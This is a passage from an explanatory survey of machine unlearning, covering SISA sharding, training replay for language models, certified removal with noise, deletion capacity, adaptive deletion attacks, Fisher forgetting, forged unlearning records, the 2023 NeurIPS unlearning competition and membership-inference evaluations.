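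In their main tests, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards and 50 slices and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. The datasets were shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the ImageNet photographs, and a smaller version of ImageNet. The predicted speedups below combine the effects of sharding and slicing when the points to delete are chosen at random.

| Dataset | Records | Requests | Predicted speedup | Reported speedup | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
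|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 4.2 | 4.63 | Under 2 |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 18 | 2.2 | 2.45 | Under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 7.9 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

SISA's speedup depends on the number of deletion requests, and ImageNet had the most because it is the largest dataset. The ImageNet result therefore doesn't show that SISA saves little time on hard tasks. Mini-ImageNet is also hard, and with only four requests it had the highest speedup.

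Deletion requests may be rarer in practice than in these tests. Bourtoule and colleagues cited Google figures suggesting about one request per million records. At that rate, a dataset of ten million records would receive about ten requests, few enough for 20 shards to help.

A developer who can predict who will request deletion could also group their records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with three countries whose residents had different attitudes to privacy. This grouping reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warned that people a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and that grouping their records could make the model's predictions less fair.

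### Accuracy, storage and other costs

SISA loses accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards, each model trained on the Purchase dataset has about 6,250 examples of each of its two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which leaves each model only about 64 photographs per class. Combining the models recovers some of the lost accuracy. The developer can average their confidence in each label instead of giving each model one vote, so that a model's second choice also counts. Averaged over the ImageNet tests, this reduced the loss in top-5 accuracy from 16.14 to 11.77 percentage points, relative to the 92.87% scored by a single model trained on all the data. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses.

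Another remedy is to start every shard's model from one already trained on other data. Bourtoule and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using ten shards. With this starting point, sharding lowered top-5 accuracy by less than one point and accuracy on the single best guess by about four. Deletion remains exact for the CIFAR-100 photographs, but deleting an ImageNet photograph would mean retraining the starting model and everything built on it.

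SISA also needs space to store the saved weights. Twenty shards of 50 slices each produce 1,000 sets of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues thought this was a good trade because storage on Google Cloud cost $0.026 per gigabyte a month, while the cheapest graphics processor cost $0.25 an hour. But the space needed grows with the size of the model. A saved copy of a fairly small language model can take 11 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would take 11 terabytes. A developer could use far fewer slices, as the hospital did, and lose little speed.

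The developer also has to run all 20 models for every prediction, and measurements of retraining time don't include this computation. For a chatbot that answers millions of questions, the extra computation would probably matter more than storage.

Later researchers found further limits to SISA. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists among its weaknesses the heavy retraining needed when deletion requests affect several shards at once. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that estimate the answers to database queries, such as how many customers live in a city. Each model was trained on only some of the customers, so the researchers added up the models' answers instead of taking a majority vote.

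Researchers still build on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove a whole class from an image classifier. The paper divides the data into structured subsets because random sharding would put examples of the class in nearly every shard, which would defeat the purpose of sharding.

### Replaying the training of a language model

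Training 20 separate language models would be expensive, and each would learn from much less text. A more recent approach keeps a single model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) described a program that logs, for every small batch, which examples it contained, the random seed, and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. The program also saves occasional copies of the weights and of the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training methods use to adjust their updates.

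To delete some examples, the program finds the latest copy of the model saved before any of them appeared in training. It repeats the training from there with the same batches and seeds, but replaces the deleted examples with dummy text that has no effect on the weights.

X compared the result with a separate training run that had the same gaps. The largest test used Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. After a random 5% of the examples were deleted, all 2,775,208,960 model parameters matched exactly, as did the optimiser's state. Tests on a smaller Pythia model and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B also gave exact matches. The two runs shared much of their code, so the comparison could have missed a bug that affected both. The log for the largest model took up only about four megabytes.

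The method is exact but usually slow. Deleting the 5% took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the program can skip only the first. It therefore has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one example and 95% for 20.

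Repeated passes make this worse, because every example appears in the first one. A random example first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass, so if training makes five passes, the program can skip only 10% of the training. SISA's slices avoid this problem by keeping some of the data out of the early stages. Replay saves more when all the deleted examples come late. In a test with the smaller Pythia model, deleting 1% of the examples from late in the training required repeating 41% of the training.

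The method works only if the developer kept the log from the beginning and saved a suitable copy, so it can't repair a model trained in the usual way. It also requires the same software and type of hardware, and X tested it only on single processors. His experiments continued the training of models that other developers had already trained, so a deleted example's influence would remain if the example had also been in that earlier training.

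Exactness is also narrower here than in Ginart and colleagues' definition, because replay reproduces one particular training run, with gaps where the deleted examples were. In X's tests, repacking the remaining examples into full batches gave different weights, even though neither run used the deleted examples. He considers either result a legitimate target, as long as the developer specifies which one.

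For the Llama test, X deleted 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The model's scores on the deleted questions barely changed, perhaps because the remaining examples had taught it similar things, or because training had taught it little about these authors. X had not measured the model before that training, so his experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Data used only in fine-tuning or in context

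Many organisations never train a language model from scratch. They take an existing one and adapt it to their own data, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. X cites three systems from 2025 that make deletion from this added data exact and more efficient:

- S3T, by Chowdhury and colleagues, adds small trainable components in sequence and separates the data among them, so that a deletion affects only some of the components.
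- LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, which are inputs that steer the model. A deletion requires retraining only the prompt that used the record.
- Muresanu and colleagues don't fine-tune the model at all. They put examples in its context, the text it reads before answering, and a developer can delete an example by taking it out.

S3T and LMEraser apply SISA's idea to the small part of the system that learns from the new data. The third approach, which puts examples in the model's context, is closer to the programs that postpone their computation until someone asks for a prediction. A deletion may still require some work, because if the developer chose the examples by comparing them with a larger collection, removing one record from that collection might change which examples she should use. Examples in the context are also readable text, so the model might repeat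 them to a user before anyone asks for their deletion.

All three systems assume that the base model was not trained on the data that people may want removed. A hospital that adapts a public model to its own patient records can probably meet this condition. A company asked to remove a web page from the base model's training data can't use these methods and would have to retrain the base model.

They also require the developer to know which records to delete. As Xu and colleagues note, a request to remove a fact or an ability may not identify any records, in which case the developer doesn't know which shard, log entry or prompt to change.

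## Certified removal and the first guarantees, 2019 to 2021

SISA and replay match retraining exactly, but they have to repeat part of the training. In November 2019, a month before SISA appeared online, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues proposed correcting the finished model in a single step (*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*). The corrected model differs slightly from a retrained one, so they used random noise to mask the difference and proved a limit on how well anyone could tell the two apart.

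### From differential privacy to certified removal

The limit comes from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Suppose a hospital announces that 412 of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the missing one. To prevent this, the hospital can add a random whole number to the total, with probabilities that fall by about 10% with each step away from zero. The hospital is then almost as likely to announce 415 if the true total is 411 as if it is 412. One patient's record can therefore change the probability of any announcement by at most the factor e^ε from the introduction, with ε = 0.1.

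The same idea applies to training, with the model in place of the total. If leaving out any one record changes the probability of every possible model by a factor of at most e^ε, a company could leave its model unchanged after a deletion request, because training without the record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. The record's small influence would remain. Guo and colleagues had a more practical concern that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, because the noise has to hide every record that anyone might later ask to delete.

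Certified removal lets the company look at the record first. Guo and colleagues define it by applying the (ε, δ) guarantee from the introduction to the models that removal and retraining produce. The guarantee must hold for every dataset and every record in it. If ε is 1, δ is 0 and an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the company retrained the model or used the removal method, inspecting the model can make her at most 73% sure of either. When δ is above 0, it is roughly the chance that this limit fails.

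Guo and colleagues showed why it isn't enough for the corrected weights to be close to the retrained ones. Suppose a word appears in only one training message. A model retrained without that message may give the word a weight of exactly zero, so anyone who sees a weight of 0.001 in the corrected model can tell that the message was once there.

### The Newton step and the noise that covers it

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights w that minimise

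L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w.

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on each of the n examples. The middle term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the weights small. The last term adds the noise, because b is a list of random numbers that the program draws before training.

At the best weights, w*, the pulls of all the examples, the penalty and the noise balance. Deleting an example removes its pull and upsets the balance, so the program corrects the weights to

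w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's share of the loss, or its pull on the weights. H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, a table of how quickly their pulls change as the weights move. The update is one step of Newton's method, which treats the loss as a parabola and jumps to its lowest point. In least squares the loss is a parabola, so the step gives exactly the retrained weights and is equivalent to the old rank-one formula. With other losses it leaves a small error.

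A model with one weight shows the size of this error. A hospital has treated 100 patients, 60 of whom recovered, and its model predicts the same probability of recovery for everyone, p = 1/(1 + e^−w). This is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, reduced to its simplest form. Without the penalty and the noise, training gives p = 0.6 and w = ln 1.5, or 0.40547. A patient who recovered then asks for deletion:

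1. Her record pulls the weight upwards with a strength of 1 − p = 0.4.
2. Each of the other 99 records contributes p(1 − p) = 0.24 to the curvature, for a total of 23.76.
3. The program lowers the weight by 0.4 / 23.76 = 0.01684, to 0.38863.
4. Retraining on the remaining 59 recoveries and 40 failures would give ln(59/40), or 0.38866.

The correction reduces the imbalance among the remaining pulls from 0.4 to 0.00067. Guo and colleagues call this imbalance the gradient residual. Even a tiny residual can reveal something about the deleted record, so they need the noise.

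If the program trained with noise b and the correction leaves a residual u, the corrected weights are exactly those that retraining would have found with noise b − u. When u is small compared with the usual size of b, the two noise values are almost equally likely, so the weights give little indication of which procedure produced them. If b comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as the residual is no larger than

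σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

This is the model's removal budget, which is 0.228 when σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Noise with σ = 1 does little harm in the example, where b = 1 would lower the predicted probability of recovery from 60% to 59%.

After each deletion, the program calculates an upper bound on the new residual and adds it to a running total. If the total exceeds the budget, the program retrains from scratch with fresh noise. The bound for the patient's deletion is 0.0070, about ten times the true residual, so the budget covers 32 deletions of that size. If the hospital had left its model unchanged, the residual of 0.4 would have exceeded the budget at the first request.

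The worst-case bound on one residual is

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C is the largest pull any example can have and γ measures how fast the curvature changes. More data therefore makes each deletion use less of the budget. So does a stronger penalty, but too strong a penalty makes the model inaccurate. The company can also delete m records in one step, although the worst-case bound then grows with m² instead of m, because the program calculates the curvature only once.

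### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues compared the time for one removal with the time for training:

| Data | Task | Removal | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | Recognising types of scene | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST | Judging whether film reviews are positive | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | Reading house numbers | 0.27 s | 1.5 h |

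Certified removal made models less accurate. On the scene photographs, a model that could remove more than 10,000 of its million training photographs, or about 1%, before retraining scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. On the handwritten digits, the bound that the program calculated from the data was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, and the true residual was much smaller still.

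Removing some records used up much more of the budget than removing others. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s had the greatest influence on the weights, while typical ones had almost none. For the same reason, removing the record of a patient with an unusual medical history would probably use up more of the budget, and such a patient may also have more reason to request removal.

For the scenes and film reviews, an existing neural network converted each photograph or text into a list of numbers. Guo and colleagues used these lists to train the linear model, from which data could be removed. They assumed that the networks had been trained on public data that nobody would need to remove, so the guarantee doesn't cover the people who posted the billion Instagram photographs used to train the scene network.

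For the house numbers, they dropped this assumption. They used certified removal only for the final linear layer and trained the rest of the network with differential privacy. At an ε of about 0.1, with allowance for ten removals, this combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

### Long sequences of requests

The running total in Guo and colleagues' method never goes down, so a model that keeps receiving requests must eventually retrain. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) introduced a method that can handle requests indefinitely. After each request, the program trains for a fixed number of steps on the updated data, starting from its current weights, as in Tsai and colleagues' warm start. It then adds noise to a copy of the weights and publishes the copy.

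The errors don't build up because, for a suitable loss, every step reduces the distance to the best weights by at least a fixed proportion. Suppose three steps cut the distance to an eighth of what it was, and one deletion moves the best weights by at most one unit. If the program starts within 1/7 of a unit of the old best weights, it is within 8/7 of a unit of the new ones, and three steps bring it back to within 1/7. The same limit holds after any number of deletions, so the noise never has to increase.

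However, every step uses the whole dataset, and the saving over retraining may be modest. In Neel and colleagues' comparison, the number of extra steps needed to retrain to the same accuracy is proportional to log(εn/√d), where n is the number of records and d is the number of weights. For a million records, 100 weights and ε = 1, the logarithm is about 12.

The program also has to store the noiseless weights as a starting point for the next request. These weights are secret, and the guarantee doesn't apply to anyone who breaks in and reads them. Neel and colleagues gave a "perfect" version that stores only the published weights, but it needs slightly more computation per request and works only for the best-behaved loss functions.

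Fresh noise also helps protect the privacy of people whose data is deleted. Min Chen and colleagues had shown in 2020 that someone who sees a model both before and after a deletion may learn more about the deleted person than if that person had never requested it. In the hospital example, someone who sees the predicted probability fall from 60% to 59.6% can infer that the patient who left had recovered. Guo and colleagues' noise doesn't hide this, because b stays the same after the deletion. Neel and colleagues draw new noise for each published model, so even the two models together reveal little.

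### How many deletions a model can survive

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) judged an unlearned model by its performance on new data, whereas earlier researchers had used its loss on the remaining training data. They defined deletion capacity as the largest number of training records that can be deleted while the model's expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible, even if the deleted records are the ones whose removal raises that loss most.

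Suppose a treatment works half the time, and a hospital estimates its success rate from 1,000 patients, 500 of whom recovered. If 166 recovered patients ask for deletion, subtracting their records leaves 334 recoveries among 834 patients, an estimate of about 0.400. The loss, measured as squared error, is then 0.0099 above the best possible. If the allowed increase is 0.01, the deletion capacity is 166, because one more such deletion would exceed it. Retraining on the remaining records would give the same estimate, so the increase comes from losing the records rather than from subtracting them instead of retraining. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems every unlearning method has a limit of this kind, even with access to all the remaining data.

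They then compared methods that use the deleted records with methods that rely on differential privacy alone. Adding independent noise of size s to each of d weights moves the model a distance of about s√d. With differential privacy alone, the noise has to cover the whole distance that m deletions from n records could move the weights, which is roughly proportional to m/n. If the method first uses the deleted records to take a Newton step, the noise has to cover only the remaining error, which is proportional to (m/n)². The damage from the noise is therefore about √d × m/n with differential privacy alone and √d × (m/n)² with the Newton step. Keeping the damage below a fixed level allows about n/√d deletions with differential privacy alone and n/d^(1/4) with the Newton step. For a million records and 10,000 weights, the limits are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants.

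Unlike Guo and colleagues' method, theirs adds the noise only when someone requests a deletion. It needs the deleted records and the saved curvature table, but none of the remaining data. For a model with d weights, the table has d² entries, which is 100 million for 10,000 weights and a trillion for a million weights. The paper's title refers to the oddity of storing information about the data in order to forget it.

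Later research suggests that some such storage is often unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied methods that receive only the model and the records to delete. They showed that two datasets can produce the same model yet require very different ones after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 1, 5 and 9 have a median of 5, and so do 4, 5 and 9. Deleting the 9 should change the median to 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, but someone who knows only the original median and the deleted number can't tell which is right. A model that must handle arbitrary deletions this way may have to retain more about its training data than an ordinary one, which is a drawback if the purpose is privacy.

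Deletion capacity became a common way to compare methods. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap that Sekhari and colleagues had left between the upper and lower limits for methods based on differential privacy. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) claims a higher capacity than earlier methods. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds a second measure, the number of deletions possible within a given computing time. Methods need to be judged on both accuracy and time, because retraining from scratch would always win on accuracy alone and a model that ignored its data would always win on time alone. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) applies deletion capacity to users who train a model together without a central server, and finds that with differential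 privacy the capacity rises with the number of users and falls with the number of weights.

### Requests that depend on the published model

Most of these guarantees assumed that people decide whether to request deletion without looking at the model. In practice, they may request it because of what the model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Gupta, Jung and colleagues, showed that such requests can break otherwise exact guarantees, including that of sharded training.

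Their example uses 300 different records, each of which appears twice in the data. The program splits the 600 copies at random among three shards. Each shard's model memorises its own records and gives no answer for any others, and the system outputs the majority answer. For about 200 records, the two copies are in different shards, so two of the three models answer correctly and the system gets the record right. For the other 100 or so, both copies are in one shard and the system gets the record wrong.

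If everyone whose record the system gets right asks for deletion, SISA removes those records and leaves the others where they are. It then gets every remaining record wrong. Retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two-thirds of it right. The two results are easy to tell apart, so no useful guarantee holds.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three datasets of small images, assuming the attacker could see each shard's model. They guessed which shard held each image by checking which model was most confident about it, then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. Full retraining would leave that half with the less accurate models 50% of the time, but after SISA's deletions the rate differed detectably from 50%. Adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated the attack with a small loss of accuracy.

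Their repair uses differential privacy to hide how the program split the data, whereas it normally hides the data itself. The system adds noise to the shards' votes so that its answers reveal little about the split. Each answer still reveals something, so the system must retrain with a new split after a certain number of answers. If ε is 0.5 for the whole series and 0.01 for each answer, and δ is one in a million, their formula permits 22 answers. With only 20 shards, that much noise would also make a choice between two labels little better than a coin toss. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems would not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings.

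They said that the methods for simpler models by Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues already withstand such requests, because those methods either use no randomness or draw it after the request arrives. This is true of Sekhari and colleagues' method and the basic version of Neel and colleagues', but it does not seem true of Guo and colleagues' method, which draws its noise before training. If a patient asks for deletion only when the noise has raised the hospital's published figure, the same noise still pushes the figure up after the deletion, whereas retraining with fresh noise would be as likely to push it down.

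*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) relates the problem to history independence, the idea that a system's stored contents should not reveal the sequence of additions and deletions that produced them. It proves that a version of history independence strong enough for adaptive requests implies Gupta and colleagues' guarantee.

### Why the proofs needed convexity

Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues all proved their main results for convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and the penalty makes the bowl curve in every direction, so it has a single lowest point and only one best set of weights. Deleting one record can't move that point far. Neel and colleagues' bound on the movement is 2L/(λn), where L is the largest pull a record can have, λ is the minimum curvature and n is the number of records. Bounds like this one determine the size of the noise.

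The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and a small change in the data can send training into a different one. Even k-means has this problem, as the earlier example with two possible results showed. Retraining might therefore lead to a distant set of weights, and noise that hides a small error would not hide that difference. The Newton step can also fail. The curvature table has no inverse where the surface is flat in some direction, and the step may lead uphill where the surface curves downwards. Guo and colleagues suggested that extending their method to neural networks might require a proof that the deleted record could not have moved the model out of its valley. Sekhari and colleagues also left networks for future research.

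### Certified methods for neural networks

Differential privacy avoided the problem, because adding noise throughout training limits each record's influence whatever the shape of the loss. Under a strict guarantee, however, the noise can greatly reduce accuracy, as the 22.7% result on house numbers shows. Other researchers trained a network on data that would never need deletion, then fitted a convex model to the users' data on top of it, so the guarantee covers only the users' data.

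From 2024, researchers published certified methods designed for neural networks themselves. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) presents one for nonconvex functions, and *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) covers cases where the developer no longer has the original training data. X cites 2025 work by Koloskova and colleagues as a further extension to neural networks, and notes that such methods depend on different mechanisms and assumptions. A certificate is valid only if its assumptions hold, and a developer may be unable to check them for a large network.

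The noise is harder to tolerate in larger models. If a method adds independent noise of the same size to every weight, the total distance the model moves grows with the square root of the number of weights. A network with 100 million weights moves 100 times as far as a model with 10,000. A developer can reduce the noise by accepting a larger ε, but this weakens the guarantee. With ε = 10, a model could be about 22,000 times likelier under one procedure than under the other. Gupta and colleagues warned that companies might advertise "deletion guarantees" with values that provide very little protection, and recommended that companies always publish those values.

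Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) question whether the definition is too strict. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, they argue that requiring a model to be nearly identical to a retrained one has made efficient methods hard to develop, and that it protects against unrealistically strong attackers who may know all the remaining data. They propose a guarantee against an attacker who can obtain only what the system has stored. A system that stores less has less to protect and can delete data faster. They give an exact method of this kind for linear classifiers that learn from a selected part of the data. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who obtained the rest of the data elsewhere.

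## Forgetting in deep networks without guarantees, 2020 to 2024

The proofs behind certified removal mostly did not cover deep neural networks, which take much longer to retrain than simpler models. From 2020 many researchers changed a trained network directly and then tested whether it behaved like a retrained one. This let them work on the kind of model that companies used, but a weak test could make a poor method look successful.

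### Noise where it does least harm

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) proposed an early method that aimed to remove information from a network's weights, since suppressing the network's outputs would leave the information there.

Their definition of forgetting imagines an attacker who has the weights and can calculate anything she likes from them. Forgetting succeeds if no calculation helps her tell whether the network trained on the forget set. Let P be the distribution of weights after forgetting and Q the distribution after retraining, where the developer may add noise to both. Golatkar and colleagues measured the difference between them as

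KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of log(P/Q) over weights drawn from P,

which is zero only if the distributions are identical. No calculation from the weights can reveal a larger difference than this, so a method that makes it small protects against every attacker.

Adding a huge amount of noise to the weights would achieve this but make the network useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore looked for the noise that minimises

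loss on the retain set + λ × KL(P ‖ Q),

where a larger λ gives more importance to forgetting. For a single weight, suppose that training with and without the forget set gives values that differ by about d. Noise of standard deviation s reduces the divergence to d²/(2s²). It also raises the loss on the retain set by about Bs²/2, where B is the curvature of that loss. The best compromise is

s = (λd²/B)^(1/4).

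A weight whose curvature is 10,000 times greater therefore gets a tenth as much noise.

Calculating the curvature of a deep network takes too much computation, so Fisher forgetting estimates it from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions react to small changes in its weights. The method keeps one number per weight and ignores how the weights interact. This estimate is accurate enough for choosing the noise but too crude for a Newton step like the one in certified removal, so the method leaves that step out. It adds noise to the weights without moving them towards those of a retrained network, so it works only if the two sets of weights are already close.

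Golatkar and colleagues tested it on a network that recognised ten celebrities and had to forget 100 photographs of one of them. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network got wrong.

| Method | Forgotten photographs | Other training photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Retraining from scratch | 15.3 | 0 | 10.3 |
| More training on the retain set | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
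| Training with random labels for the forget set | 6.0 | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| Deleting the celebrity from the possible answers | 100 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| Fisher forgetting | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14.5 |

The retrained network still recognised most of the forgotten photographs because it had trained on other photographs of the same person. Fisher forgetting raised the error on the forgotten photographs about halfway to the retrained network's level, but it made the network noticeably worse on all the others.

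Random labels worked nearly as well on the forgotten photographs and did less harm elsewhere. But when Golatkar and colleagues trained each network on the forgotten photographs again, the one given random labels relearned them quickly, which suggests that the information was still in its weights. Its predictions for those photographs were also unusually uncertain, which made the photographs easier to pick out than before. Golatkar and colleagues called this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her home drew attention to it.

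They could also calculate an upper limit on the information left in the weights. The limit was below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) for a small logistic regression, about 3,300 nats for the celebrity network, and about 458,000 nats for a network that had to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. Limits this high guarantee nothing in practice, because a divergence of even 10 nats can let an attacker identify the unlearned network almost every time. The useful evidence for deep networks therefore came from the tests, and later researchers mostly relied on tests alone.

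### The same weights from different data

Some researchers judged unlearning by how close a network's weights were afterwards to those of a network retrained without the deleted data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that this comparison cannot prove that a record was unlearned, because training with and without the record can produce the same weights.

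This is possible because a network usually learns from the average of a small batch of examples. If the single-weight model from the introduction moves halfway towards the average of each batch, a batch of 10 and 30 moves it exactly as far as a batch of 15 and 25, since both average 20. If someone asks the developer to delete the 10, he can produce a training record that lists 15 and 25 instead. Every step in the record is correct and leads to the weight he already has, so he can claim to have unlearned the 10 without changing the model.

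Thudi and colleagues called this forging. In a real network the two batches have to produce nearly the same change in every weight, so the forger draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the closest match. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because an auditor who repeats the training on different hardware will get slightly different numbers from rounding and has to allow some error at each step. Thudi and colleagues reported that forging was possible on standard models and datasets.

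They concluded that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure. The developer must use a procedure that removes the record's influence and give an auditor evidence of having run it. They suggested verifiable computation, a set of techniques that let an outsider check that a computer ran a particular program.

Thudi and colleagues said their argument invalidated all existing approximate methods. It defeats any claim that rests only on the final weights, but it is less damaging to definitions like those of Ginart, Golatkar and their colleagues, which already compare the whole range of models that two procedures can produce. An audit is also less useful for approximate methods than for retraining, because even if a company proves that it ran Fisher forgetting, someone still has to find out how much the method removes.

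*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit. It proposes a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test without comparing the model to a retrained one. It proves that a model that meets this condition and remains useful satisfies a form of the older definition.

### The 2023 competition

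NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held the first competition on unlearning in 2023. The organisers judged each entry by running it hundreds of times and comparing the results with hundreds of retrained networks. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition and analyses the best entries.

Entrants had to alter a network that assigned photographs of people's faces to one of ten age groups. The network was right about 96% of the time on new photographs. The forget set contained about 2% of the training photographs, and the organisers kept all the photographs of any one person in the same set, as if some users had asked for deletion. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the network. The code had to process 512 copies of the network in eight hours, or about 56 seconds each.

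The organisers scored an entry as follows:

1. They ran it 512 times on the original network and also trained 512 networks from scratch on the retain set.
2. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every network was in the correct age group.
3. They tried many rules for telling the unlearned networks from the retrained ones by this confidence, such as "above 90% means unlearned", and kept the most successful rule.
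4. They used that rule's error rates to estimate ε, the measure of difference used in certified removal.

If the rule mislabels a fraction a of one kind of network and b of the other, the estimate is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a).

Suppose the best rule mislabels 20% of the retrained networks and 10% of the unlearned ones. Ignoring δ, which is tiny, ε is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. An entry's points for a photograph halved with each 0.5 increase in ε, so an entry with this ε would earn a sixteenth of the maximum. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set, then reduced the score if the unlearned networks were less accurate than the retrained ones.

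Unlike a certificate, an ε estimated this way reflects only the organisers' own rules, and a better rule might have produced a higher estimate. Researchers had already used attacks to find lower bounds on the ε of differentially private training. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites both that work and the literature on certified unlearning.

The competition attracted 1,338 people in 1,121 teams. Most of the leading entries first damaged the network to erase the forget set, then repaired it by training on the retain set. They differed mainly in how they did the damage:

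- **Fanchuan** trained the network to give every age group the same probability for each forgotten photograph. It then alternated between training on the retain set and making the network's outputs for forgotten photographs less like those for retained ones.
- **Kookmin** reset 30% of the weights in the layers that process the image, choosing them by how strongly the forget and retain sets pulled on them.
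- **Seif** added random noise to those layers, without using Fisher information to decide where.
- **Sebastian** reset the 99% of weights closest to zero, then trained the network to be about as uncertain as the original.

Several of these entries scored higher than the best published methods. Sebastian forgot best but also lost the most accuracy, as expected of a method that resets 99% of the weights. The organisers acknowledged that the entrants had the advantage of weeks spent improving this particular score, and tuned the published methods to the same score to make the comparison fairer.

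The gains did not always carry over to other data. When the organisers tried the entries on handwritten characters with only light tuning, some still did better than the published methods, but the organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan. They tested only one type of network, so the results are weak evidence about other types.

They also checked a simpler measure that was probably the most common in published research, the gap between the unlearned and retrained networks' accuracy on the forget set. Methods with similar gaps often had very different forgetting scores, because two networks can classify the same number of photographs correctly but differ in which ones they get right or how confident they are.

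The more careful measure requires far more computation. Its most thorough version used 1,024 retrained networks for each estimate and repeated this 20 times with new networks, for a total of 20,480. Versions that reused networks needed less computation and mostly ranked the entries in the same order. But a company that had to evaluate every deletion this way would do better to retrain once. Triantafillou and colleagues noted that it could avoid evaluating every deletion only if it had good evidence that a method tested on one forget set would work on the next.

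### Weak tests and a false sense of privacy

The competition tested each photograph separately, whereas most researchers had used one membership test for the whole forget set. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that using a single test made unlearning look more private than it was.

Suppose networks that never trained on a clear photograph of a dog classify it with 95% confidence, and networks that trained on it and then unlearned it do so with 99% confidence. For a blurred photograph, the figures are 30% and 60%. An attacker using a single cut-off of 80% would conclude that every network had trained on the clear photograph and none had trained on the blurred one, so she would be right half the time. With separate cut-offs of 97% and 45%, she would always be right.

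Hayes and colleagues built such an attack by adapting a strong membership test called LiRA. For each image, they collected networks that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and others that had never trained on it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence on the image, then checked which curve better matched the confidence of the network under attack.

They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then applied each unlearning method to 40 different forget sets per network, each containing 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, both their attack and the best common test identified training images more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective methods, the common test was right less than 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Their attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the common test were right 55% of the time,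 their attack would be right 60% to 65% of the time.

One of those two methods was SCRUB, which changes the network's predictions on the forget set while keeping its other predictions similar. It stops when the network is about as accurate on the forget set as on new images. This accuracy is an average, so the network may still fit some of the forgotten images too well at that point and fit others suspiciously badly. Every method left some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before.

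Unlearning could also reduce the privacy of people who had not asked for it. One method, which raises the error on the forget set while training on the retain set, made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues thought the extra training made the network fit those images too closely, and suggested adding differential privacy to that training to prevent this.

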